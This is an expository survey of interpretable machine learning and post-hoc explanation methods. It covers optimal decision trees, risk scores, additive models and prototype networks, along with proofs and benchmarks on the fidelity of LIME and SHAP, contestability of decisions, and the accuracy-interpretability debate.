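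*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) describes how GOSDT does this. GOSDT uses the same formula as CORELS but counts endpoints instead of rules. To save work, it treats each group of people as a separate problem. Asking about sex and then age leads to the same group of young men as asking about age and then sex, and the best way to divide that group further doesn't depend on how the tree reached it, so GOSDT solves the problem once and reuses the answer. It also keeps an upper and a lower limit on how well each group can be handled, so it can often reject a question before working out everything that would follow from it. If the user stops the search early, GOSDT reports how far the current tree could be from the best one.

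Numerical inputs cause the most trouble, since a tree can split the data at any gap between recorded values. Ages from 18 to 90 in whole years give 72 possible yes-or-no questions. Some programs consider only a selection of these, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a common shortcut of this kind reduced the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a version of GOSDT that first trains a less readable model, a combination of many small trees, and uses it to estimate which parts of the search can be skipped. In the paper's tests on arrest and credit data, this version matched the accuracy of a commercial tree-building program in less time.

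### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives people whole-number points, as Burgess's parole table did. A risk score also has a table that converts the total into a probability. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give an example for the risk that a breast lesion is cancerous, based on patients who had a biopsy:

- oval shape: −2 points
- irregular shape: 4 points
- sharply defined edge: −5 points
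- spiky edge: 2 points
- aged 60 or over: 3 points

A 64-year-old with an oval, sharply defined lesion scores −2 − 5 + 3 = −4, which the table converts to a risk of 13.8%. If the edge were spiky instead, she would score 3 and her risk would be 57.6%. A doctor who is unsure about the edge can see at once how much depends on it. The table follows a standard formula, in which 3.27 is a scaling factor worked out here from the printed risks:

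risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 2) / 3.27))

Experts built many medical scores by choosing the points themselves or by rounding the weights from logistic regression, a common statistical method that gives each input a decimal weight. Liu and colleagues explain why rounding tends to work badly. To keep the number of inputs small, modellers often penalise the total size of the weights. This pushes many weights to zero but also shrinks the rest, which makes the model worse even before rounding. If the largest weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The last three add up to 0.85, about as much as the second or third weight, but a patient with all three features gets no points for them. Multiplying every weight by four before rounding gives 6, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which is much closer to the original proportions. But there are endless possible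 multipliers, and none of them undoes the earlier shrinkage.

RiskSLIM searches directly for whole-number points instead of rounding a finished model. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) minimise a measure of error called the logistic loss, plus λ times the number of inputs that receive points. The logistic loss increases as the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened.

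Calculating the loss for every possible set of points would be slow, so RiskSLIM starts with a crude approximation made of flat surfaces that never rise above the true loss. It repeatedly finds a promising set of points, calculates their true loss and adds another flat surface there. The approximation gives a lower limit on the best possible result, and the search ends when the best result found reaches that limit. Earlier methods of this kind solved a new whole-number problem from scratch at each step, which took exponentially longer as the search went on. Ustun and Rudin instead add the surfaces during a single search.

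FasterRisk is faster than RiskSLIM but doesn't prove that its result is the best possible. It adds inputs one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each stage, and then swaps inputs to get a collection of models that are almost equally good. Finally, it tries 20 multipliers for each model and rounds the weights one by one, accounting for how each choice affects the overall loss. The user can then choose among the resulting scores.

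The choice of score can change a patient's estimated risk. A second breast score in the same paper ignores oval shape and adds one point for being 45 or over. Its AUC on new patients was 0.859, compared with 0.853 for the first. Under the second score, the 64-year-old with the oval, sharply defined lesion has an estimated risk of 21.9% instead of 13.8%. Both scores are easy to read, but her doctor can't tell from them which estimate is right.

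### Additive models and the pneumonia case

Points work best with yes-or-no inputs. A patient who turns 60 gains three points overnight, although her risk has hardly changed. A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives each input a curve instead. For a yes-or-no outcome, it adds up the values of the curves:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, x₁ might be age and f₁ the curve for age. Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), so log-odds of zero mean 50%. The user sees a graph for each input and can read off how much that input added to a particular patient's log-odds.

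For example, an invented model of the risk of dying from pneumonia might start at −2.5. A patient gets +0.7 for being 76, +0.5 for low blood pressure and −0.4 for having asthma. The total is −1.7, which converts to a risk of 15.4%.

An explainable boosting machine is a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees. Each tree uses a single input and corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. The software then adds together all the trees that use the same input, such as age, to get one curve for that input. These curves can show sudden changes that a smoother curve would hide. Rudin and colleagues mention a model that showed a jump in mortality at around retirement age.

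In a plain GAM, low blood pressure adds the same amount to the risk score at age 30 as at age 80. Modellers can let the effect of one input vary with another by adding pairwise terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂). The user sees each pairwise term as a coloured map with one input on each axis.

The negative value for asthma in the example comes from the pneumonia case that Lipton describes. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another method produced readable rules, and one of them gave patients with asthma a lower risk, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected the asthma pattern, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns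 the network contained, so they decided not to use it on patients.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a GAM that included pairwise terms. Its graphs showed the asthma effect and similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Because the model adds up its terms, they could suggest two simple repairs. A modeller can delete the asthma term, or an expert can redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented example, deleting the term raises the patient's predicted risk from 15.4% to 21.4%, and changing the term from −0.4 to +0.3 raises the risk to 26.9%.

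Removing the asthma column before training might not have worked, because the model could have picked up the same pattern from another column, such as inhaler prescriptions. Editing the model after training avoids some of this problem, but an expert has to judge what the new value should be, because the hospitals had few records of patients with asthma who received ordinary care. The edited model would probably also be less accurate on held-out records from the same hospitals, so a modeller who looked only at that accuracy figure would have had a reason to leave the error in.

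### Interpretable networks for images

None of these methods works directly on a photograph or a scan, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, researchers have tried to build neural networks whose intermediate steps people can recognise.

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of images it saw in training. Rudin and colleagues describe ProtoPNet, which identifies bird species. Its first layers convert each patch of the photograph into a list of numbers. During training, the network learns a set of typical patches for each species, then replaces each one with the closest real patch from a training photograph of that species, so that people can look at it. For a new photograph, it measures how closely any part of the image matches each prototype and calculates

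score for a species = w₁ × similarity to prototype 1 + w₂ × similarity to prototype 2 + …

The user sees pairs of patches. One pair might show that the bird's head resembles that of a clay-coloured sparrow, and another might do the same for its wing bars. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, these comparisons are part of the calculation that produced the answer.

Barnett and colleagues (2021) adapted the design to mammograms. Their network first uses prototypes to judge whether the edge of a lump is, for example, spiky or sharply defined, and then estimates the risk of cancer from that judgement, following the way radiologists reason. To stop the network from using irrelevant parts of the image, radiologists marked the important regions on some of the training scans, and the training procedure penalised prototypes that responded to other regions.

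A network can still learn bad prototypes. Rudin and colleagues give the example of one that shows text on a mammogram, such as a patient's ID. A doctor would notice it, which is an advantage over an ordinary network, but removing it may leave one diagnosis with fewer prototypes than another and bias the result. Replacing it without retraining the whole network is an unsolved problem.

A more basic weakness is that the user can see which patches the network matched but not why they matched. Two patches of feathers might match because of their colour, their texture or a flaw in the camera. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) showed that barely visible changes to an image, including those from compressing the file, could greatly alter the similarities. A radiologist could therefore agree that two spiky edges look alike and still be wrong about what the network had compared.

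Concept bottleneck models use named features instead of example patches. Koh and colleagues (2020) trained one to grade arthritis from X-rays of the knee. The first part of the network rates features that doctors recognise, such as bone spurs, and the second part calculates the grade from those ratings alone:

image → ratings of named concepts → grade

If a radiologist sees that the model has missed a bone spur, she can correct the rating and get a new grade. This makes the model easier to work with than a prototype network. However, people must label every concept on the training images, and the model may do badly if the list of concepts leaves out something important.

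The ratings can also contain information beyond the features they are named after, which Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) call leakage. For example, a network might learn to rate bone spurs at 0.81 when the joint is narrow and 0.83 when it isn't. The radiologist would read either number as a probable spur, but the second part of the network can use the difference to recover information about the joint. Correcting the bone-spur rating would then change more than she intended. Using only yes-or-no ratings reduces the problem but can also reduce accuracy.

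### When a glass-box model is unreadable

A model can belong to an interpretable type and still be too complex for people to read. Rudin says that greedy methods can produce trees with 200 conditions when a tree with five would be equally accurate. A user can still follow one case through a large tree from top to bottom, but understanding a prediction from an additive model requires checking every curve, because any of them can affect it.

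Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the maps in GAMs with pairwise terms often have irregular contours and sudden local changes, so an expert cannot easily check them against what is known about the subject. There can also be many maps. The explainable boosting machine in Koike's tests allows five pairs per input by default, which could mean 21 curves and 105 maps for a diabetes dataset with 21 inputs. Koike's example for survival on the Titanic uses far fewer pairs, but the curves for age and ticket price are still jagged. An expert who sees a dip at one particular age has to decide whether it reflects something real, like the jump at retirement, or an accident of the data.

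Koike proposes replacing the irregular maps with simple ones. In a bivariate additive model, or BAM, each map has a single smooth hill or valley, and training determines which two inputs it covers. Eight numbers describe the shape completely: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle and its width in four directions. The map's contribution fades towards zero away from the centre.

The Titanic version has three maps. The first raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, the second lowers it for adults in the cheaper classes, and the third raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, who died, the starting value is −0.010 and the three maps contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The total is about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Almost all of the total comes from the second map.

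With 15 maps, BAM was more accurate than an explainable boosting machine without pairs on two of six datasets and less accurate on the other four. Its advantage over that model was large for bicycle rentals, where the inputs interact strongly. It was clearly less accurate than an explainable boosting machine with pairs at predicting bicycle rentals and house prices. On the diabetes data, its AUC was 0.824, compared with 0.825 for an ordinary logistic regression, which would be the simpler choice.

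Koike makes a good case that standard pairwise maps are hard to check, but does not test whether people understand the simpler ones better. Each map is easier to describe, but the whole model may not be, because the same input can appear in several maps. To see how sex affects survival in the Titanic model, a reader has to combine the first map with the third, and this could become difficult with 15 overlapping hills. Koike leaves overlap to future work.

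The smallest possible model isn't always the best choice. Rudin and colleagues note that people distrust explanations that seem too simple for a complicated subject. They suggest that a lender might prefer several small models, for example one for the length of an applicant's credit history and another for past defaults, with a final model to combine them.

### Computing time and expert labour

Nobody knows a method for finding the best tree or whole-number score that is fast in every case. Adding inputs is usually worse than adding records, because the number of possible models can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues estimated that the best tree methods could produce a small tree from thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes. RiskSLIM could take up to an hour on data of similar size and works best with commercial optimisation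 software. An hour is acceptable for a model that a hospital will use for years, but frustrating for a doctor who wants to change one requirement and try again. FasterRisk takes minutes on a laptop. Post-hoc explanations are usually easier to compute, since many need only standard calculations on a finished model.

The larger demand may be on experts' time. Someone who knows the subject has to decide what would count as readable, choose sensible inputs and examine the results. A readable model also tends to expose faults in the data, as the asthma case shows, which someone then has to investigate. For image models, specialists may have to mark regions or label concepts on the training scans.

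Optimisation can save some of this labour. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding inputs by hand for a screening questionnaire for adult attention deficit hyperactivity disorder before using the optimisation software RiskSLIM. When doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital worked with Ustun and Rudin on a score for the risk of seizures in intensive care, the software could include the doctors' practical requirements in its search from the start.

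Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions the extra work is a smaller burden than a flawed model would be. That is plausible for a sepsis alert used on thousands of patients, especially if one team can build the model for many hospitals to share. A small lender or a local benefits office would find the argument harder to act on because, as Rudin acknowledges, many organisations have no analysts who know how to build interpretable models.

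## Proofs and tests of explanations added to black boxes

An organisation that lacks the skills to build an interpretable model can still use a black box and add post-hoc explanations with free software. Whether those explanations make up for the model's opacity depends on what the software calculates and what people infer from the results.

### How four common methods work

Suppose a lender's black box refuses a loan to Ana, who earns $40,000 a year, owes $15,000 and has missed one payment. LIME looks for a simple formula that behaves like the black box for people similar to her:

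1. Make many copies of Ana's record, each with slightly different values.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies closest to the real record.
4. Fit a linear formula to the black box's outputs.
5. Report the weight of each input in that formula.

If debts get a negative weight, owing less should raise the predicted chance of approval for someone in Ana's position. The user has to choose how much the copies differ from the original, and the weights depend on that choice. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, warn that when a model predicts a quantity, the standard LIME program stores the weights twice, with opposite signs. A developer who reads the more obvious set gets every effect backwards.

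SHAP compares Ana's prediction with the average for a group of other people and divides the difference among her inputs:

1. Choose a comparison group, usually the training records.
2. Start with all of Ana's inputs hidden, so that the prediction is the group's average.
3. Reveal her inputs one at a time, filling in the hidden ones from the comparison group, and record how much each step changes the average prediction.
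4. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs.
5. Average the changes for each input.

These averages are called Shapley values, and they always add up to the difference between Ana's prediction and the group's average. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), no other attribution method has the same four mathematical properties. Two of these are that inputs with identical effects get equal shares and that an input with no effect gets nothing. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million combinations of hidden and revealed inputs, so programs usually approximate the values, as *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

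A saliency map shows which pixels have the most influence on an image model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as a pixel changes:

1. Run the network on the image and choose a label, such as "tumour".
2. For each pixel, calculate how quickly the score for that label would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
3. Colour the pixels with the highest rates.

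More elaborate saliency maps average the gradient over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) or add it up along a path from a blank image to the real one (integrated gradients). Rudin objects that a map shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, one photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so someone who saw only the husky map might think it explained the label.

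A counterfactual explanation comes from a search:

1. Change one or more of Ana's inputs and run the model again.
2. Keep the changed records that reverse the decision.
3. Measure how far each of them is from her real record.
4. Report the closest one, for example "you would have got the loan with debts of $14,000".

Most programs return a close record rather than the closest one because finding the closest takes too long. The developer also has to decide what "close" means, for example whether $1,000 of debt counts as a bigger change than one missed payment.

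### Two models with the same Shapley values

An attribution can be perfectly accurate and still not tell Ana what she needs to know. Suppose the lender uses only two yes-or-no inputs, a missed payment and large debts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One possible model refuses only people with both problems, and another refuses anyone with either. Ana has both, so her case is (1,1), and the comparison is someone with neither, (0,0).

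| Missed payment, large debts | Model that needs both | Model that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 (approve) | 0 (approve) |
| (1,0) | 0 (approve) | 1 (refuse) |
| (0,1) | 0 (approve) | 1 (refuse) |
| (1,1) | 1 (refuse) | 1 (refuse) |

In the model that requires both inputs, revealing the missed payment first changes nothing, and then revealing the debts raises the output from 0 to 1. In the opposite order, revealing the missed payment causes the increase. Each input therefore contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, an average of 0.5. In the model that requires only one of the inputs, whichever is revealed first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each again averages 0.5.

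Now suppose a clerk recorded the missed payment by mistake. Correcting it would get Ana the loan under the model that refuses only when both problems are present, but not under the model that refuses when either is. The Shapley values attribute half of the refusal to the missed payment under both models, so Ana can't tell from them whether the mistake changed the decision, though she might reasonably assume it did. The lender could easily find out by correcting the record and running the model again.

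Larger models have the same problem. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that, with three or more inputs, altering a function can change the best order for adding the inputs without changing any Shapley value.

### Proofs about fidelity and inference

Rudin mainly objects to explanations that are themselves models. If the explanation model always matched the black box, a lender could make decisions with it and wouldn't need the black box. Otherwise, some explanations are wrong. An explanation model that agrees with the black box on 90% of 5,000 loan applications is wrong about the other 500. Users can't tell which ones, so Rudin concludes that they can't trust the explanations or the black box.

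Two models can also produce similar outputs for different reasons. Rudin describes a black box that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in American data. An explanation model that used race might match the black box's predictions fairly well. A defendant would then read that the original model predicted his arrest because he was black, although it never used his race.

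This argument is weaker against narrower explanations. If the lender reruns the model with $1,000 less debt and the application is approved, the counterfactual explanation is exactly true, even though it couldn't replace the model. The Shapley values in Ana's example were also exact, but we can't infer from them what would happen if one input changed.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of inference is unreliable for a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. In these methods, the attributions for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output for the comparison group. If the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input also gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

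For example, suppose a model uses only income and gives Ana, who earns $40,000, a 50% chance of approval. If the average for the comparison group is also 50%, her income must get an attribution of zero, because there is no difference to explain. But at $40,000, the predicted chance could be rising steeply with income, falling steeply or not changing at all.

The general proof works in a similar way. For neural networks and other flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues can choose how the model behaves near Ana's record and then change its behaviour far away until the attribution takes any value they like. Suppose someone uses attributions to judge whether the output would rise or fall after a small increase in income. Let *a* be their lowest success rate on any model where it would rise, and *b* their lowest on any model where it would fall. Then

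*a* + *b* ≤ 1

A coin toss also gets a total of 1, since it is right half the time in both cases.

This result covers the worst case, and trained models might usually be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each and taking 20 test cases per network. They checked whether attributions could predict which way a small change to an input would move the output, and whether they could predict if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradient-based methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

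The theorem has exceptions. All these methods work on linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times on altered inputs. In one example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to catch over 90% of models that are sensitive to any of ten pixels, with no false alarms. This calculation assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change.

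*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose yearly income and monthly salary contain nearly the same information. Two equally accurate models might differ, one relying mostly on income and the other on salary. If retraining replaced one model with the other, a faithful ranking would change the order of the two inputs. A stable ranking would be wrong about one of the models unless it left the inputs tied, which would make it incomplete. The proof doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for one fixed model. But a lender that retrains its model every month could give Ana a different main reason each time, even if her record and the model's accuracy stayed the same.

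### Using explanations to challenge a decision

People who receive an explanation may want to learn how to get a better result next time or to show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that common explanations are poor evidence that a decision was wrong. They count a lender's decision as wrong if the lender would have decided differently had it known the true chance of repayment for people with the applicant's recorded details.

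One example uses a standard set of 1,000 German loan applications. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks, but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger request to make approval less likely, so something seems to be wrong with the model. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was correct. The model also performed poorly overall, classifying 68% of applicants correctly when calling everyone a good risk would have been correct for 70%.

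Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this uncertainty remains even if the applicant is right that two such similar people deserve the same decision. The counterfactual then shows that the model makes a wrong decision for someone nearby, but not necessarily for the applicant. They construct a case in which each applicant has a score *x* between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repayment. The lender wants to approve people with a chance above 0.5, but its faulty model estimates the chance as

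2*x* if *x* is below 0.5, and 2 − 2*x* otherwise

An applicant with a score of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while one with a score of 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved. The first applicant could call this unfair, but neither should get the loan, and the model's mistake was approving the second.

LIME provides even weaker evidence. At a score of 0.6, it would correctly report that a higher score lowers the model's estimate, when a higher score should raise it. The estimates are clearly wrong, but the model still correctly approves everyone with a score between 0.5 and 0.7. Freiesleben and colleagues think even the most promising version of Shapley values would be less useful than LIME here, because that version relies heavily on predictions for people very unlike the applicant.

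Interpretable models share part of this problem. If Ana could read a lender's whole scoring rule, she could check her points and see how a correction would change the result, but she still wouldn't know her true chance of repaying.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence, all possible with a black box. A loan applicant can show that the lender has a fact wrong and that correcting it changes the model's decision. To do this, she needs to see her data and run the model on a limited number of alternatives. She can also submit evidence that the model never considered, such as a new employment contract. Finally, the lender can train many models in the same way, varying only choices that its data and knowledge leave open, and tell her how many would have approved the loan. If 70 out of 100 refuse her and 30 approve, at least 30 are wrong about her, whichever decision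 is right, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that European data protection law may already give people rights to this evidence.

Counterfactuals are more useful against discrimination. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that if changing only a loan applicant's race or gender would reverse the decision, she has grounds to demand that the lender revoke it, whatever her true chance of repayment. The closest counterfactual might mention only her debts, so she may need to see several. Changing only her race can still miss discrimination if the model uses a stand-in for race, such as her neighbourhood.

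### Tests of explanation methods

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran an early test of saliency maps. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, which destroys what the networks have learned. A map that depended on this learning should have changed completely, but the maps from some popular methods barely changed. These maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which a program can do without a trained network. Other methods, including the plain gradient, passed. Passing shows that a map depends on the network, but it doesn't show that a radiologist could learn anything useful from the map.

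Another test is to compare the methods with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation software at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy had counted towards refusal in one explanation and towards approval in another.

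Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on four datasets (two tabular, one of news text and one of images). For a neural network that predicted defendants' COMPAS risk level from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed more on which five inputs mattered most, but any two lists of five out of seven must have at least three inputs in common. The methods disagreed more on the news articles, where, for most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words were in the same position in both rankings.

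On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they ranked large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). But when integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

Some disagreement is reasonable, because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP compares the case with other people. Users need to know which measure fits their question, and many apparently don't. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers about how they resolved such conflicts, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or said they didn't know.

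*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more. This would help users, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are accurate. Two methods could both assign 0.5 to each of Ana's inputs, and she still wouldn't know whether correcting the missed payment would help. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's owner can manipulate explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

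Developers could instead use a quality measure to choose between explanations, but some of these measures are unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise or by shuffling the effects so that they no longer matched the right input values. They then checked how often six measures rated the original above the damaged version. The best measure, faithfulness correlation, did so 98% of the time. Two others, complexity and sparseness, did so only 32% and 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, and noise can create this concentration by randomly exaggerating the effects of some inputs. A fourth measure, infidelity, usually rated the original above the noisy version, but it rated the shuffled version above the original about two times in three.

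### The case for imperfect explanations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, thinks critics demand too much fidelity. Their complaint, which Fleisher calls the rationalisation objection, is that a method such as LIME offers a convenient story instead of a real explanation, because it uses a different calculation from the black box and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher replies that scientific models also misrepresent the things they describe. For example, physicists often treat the molecules of a gas as points that don't attract each other, which is false but helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. In the same way, the straight line that LIME fits to part of a complicated curve could help someone understand that part.

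This is a good reply to the claim that any inaccuracy makes an explanation worthless, but it doesn't show that a particular explanation is good enough. Physicists know that the simple gas model fails at high pressure, so they can avoid using it there, but Ana can't tell whether LIME's line fits the black box well near her record. *Idealization and Explainable AI* also argues that explanation models can serve as idealisations, but only "when things go well". In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) points out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to separate useful idealisations from deceptive explanations.

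Selbæk and Hammer provide the best evidence that explanations can preserve most of what a model has learned. They reason that if an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. To test SHAP, they calculated SHAP values for many training records and averaged them into one curve per input, showing, for example, the typical contribution of an income of $20,000 or $40,000. To predict a new case, they read each input's contribution off its curve and added the contributions up. They did not fit the curves to the black box's predictions, apart from setting the overall level.

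They tested this with four types of black box on 13 real tabular datasets, including medical records, spam emails and wine ratings, and nine artificial ones. They randomly split each dataset into training and test records 20 times. Besides SHAP and LIME, they included two methods that produce curves directly. Partial dependence plots show the average prediction if everyone had a given value of an input, and accumulated local effects add up the changes in prediction from small changes to that input. The table gives results for the real datasets. The middle column shows how much of the variation in the black box's predictions each reconstruction reproduced, and the last column gives the AUC for the actual yes-or-no outcomes.

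| Source of the predictions | Share of the black box's variation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 100% | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the outcomes | not applicable | 0.900 |
| SHAP | 80% | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence | 70% | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | not applicable | 0.883 |
| Accumulated local effects | 71% | 0.870 |
| LIME | 54% | 0.845 |

When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled LIME's curves, its share rose from 54% to 76%, so the curves contained much of the information but on the wrong scale. They also prove that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary when the inputs are independent. On artificial data with independent inputs, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, as expected from the proof. Real inputs are usually correlated, and SHAP did better than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets.

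Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's position. The black box was more accurate than the interpretable additive model, and the SHAP curves predicted outcomes almost as well as the additive model. A lender could therefore keep the extra accuracy and still see nearly everything an additive model would show.

However, the black box's extra accuracy came from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Curves for single inputs can't show these, so the explanation leaves out the reason for keeping the black box. Even the SHAP curves missed a fifth of the variation in its predictions, while an additive model's own curves would describe that model exactly. Selbæk and Hammer also left out one dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one of the black boxes that this failure dominated the averages.

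The reconstructions combine explanations from hundreds of records, which suits a developer who wants an overview of a model. Someone looking for an error like the asthma effect in the pneumonia model might well find it in the SHAP curves. Ana would get only the explanation of her own refusal. The study doesn't test what a person can infer from one explanation, or whether it helps anyone make a better decision. Selbæk and Hammer accept that a fidelity score can't show whether people can audit a model or contest its decisions.

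## Proofs and benchmarks on whether interpretability costs accuracy

Black boxes would have little appeal if interpretable models always predicted equally well. In Selbæk and Hammer's tests, the black boxes were slightly more accurate than an additive model trained on the same outcomes. Researchers have used proofs and experiments to find out whether such gaps are normal and what causes them.

### The two claims

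In its 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI, DARPA illustrated the common view that a more understandable model must make worse predictions. A chart compared types of model by how well they predict and how easy they are to explain. Deep learning ranked highest for prediction and lowest for explanation, decision trees were the reverse, and other methods fell in between.

Rudin objected in 2018 that the chart's axes had no units and its points were not based on data. Drawing it properly would require choosing a dataset, a measure of interpretability and particular algorithms, and comparing a tree-building method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would hardly be fair. Rudin claims only that, for tabular data with meaningful columns, neural networks and boosted trees often predict no better than much simpler models after some preparation of the data.

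In 2021, Rudin and colleagues went further, writing that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" across the whole process of collecting, cleaning and modelling data, and that interpretability often improves accuracy. But they also accept that limiting a model to very few inputs or rules almost always reduces accuracy somewhat. A black box that beats a four-line rule list therefore doesn't refute them if a larger readable model would have matched it. This makes their claim harder to test, because people can disagree about how large a model can be and still be readable.

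### Why a simple model might match the best one

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman observed that many different models often have nearly the lowest error on a dataset. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of 30 for a regression. Many of these models may be within 1% of the best, yet they differ on which inputs matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The paper says that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, and it grades random forests, which combine many decision trees, A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. Breiman did not conclude from the Rashomon effect that some of the good models would be simple.

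Later researchers turned the effect into an argument for interpretable models. For a given class of models and a small margin θ, they define

Rashomon set = all models in the class with error ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

Rashomon ratio = number of models in the Rashomon set / number of models in the class

Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers and two yes-or-no inputs:

| Group | Borrowers | Defaults |
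|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 40 | 4 |
| Missed payment only | 20 | 9 |
| Large debts only | 20 | 8 |
| Both problems | 20 | 14 |

A rule either approves or refuses each of the four groups, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The best one refuses only people with both problems. It approves 21 people who default and refuses six who would have repaid, which makes 27 errors. If θ is five percentage points, the Rashomon set includes every rule with up to 32 errors. Two other rules qualify. One refuses everyone with a missed payment (29 errors), and the other refuses everyone with large debts (31 errors). The Rashomon ratio is 3/16, or about 0.19, and two of the three rules in the set need only one input.

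Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, prove that a large Rashomon ratio makes a simple and accurate model likely. One version of the proof treats the simple models as a random sample from the larger class. If the Rashomon ratio is *r* and there are *k* simple models, the chance that at least one of them is in the Rashomon set is about

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ

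With 500 simple models, the chance is over 99% if the ratio is 1%, but only about 0.05% if the ratio is one in a million. Both figures assume that the simple models are a random sample. Real simple models are not, because they all share restrictions, such as using few inputs, that might make them inaccurate. Another version of the proof instead assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that the good models fill a region large enough to contain one of these simple neighbours.

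Neither version shows that the ratio is large for a particular dataset, and nobody can count all the models in a large class. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova, Rudin and two colleagues, argues that noisy data tend to make the ratio large. In the lender's records, many people with the same inputs had different outcomes, so several rules did about equally well. If the records were less noisy, with one default in each of the first three groups and 19 among the 20 people in the last, the best rule would make four errors and every other rule at least 22, so the Rashomon set would contain only one rule.

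Random errors in the recorded outcomes have a similar effect. If each yes-or-no outcome has a probability ρ of being wrong, a model's expected error becomes

new error = (1 − 2ρ) × old error + ρ

With ρ at 20%, models with errors of 10% and 14% would have measured errors of 26% and 28.4%, so the gap between them would shrink from 4 percentage points to 2.4. Semenova and colleagues also argue from how analysts respond to noise. Noise makes results on the training records a worse guide to results on new cases. Analysts who check their models on held-out data notice this and move to a simpler class of models, where good models usually make up a larger share.

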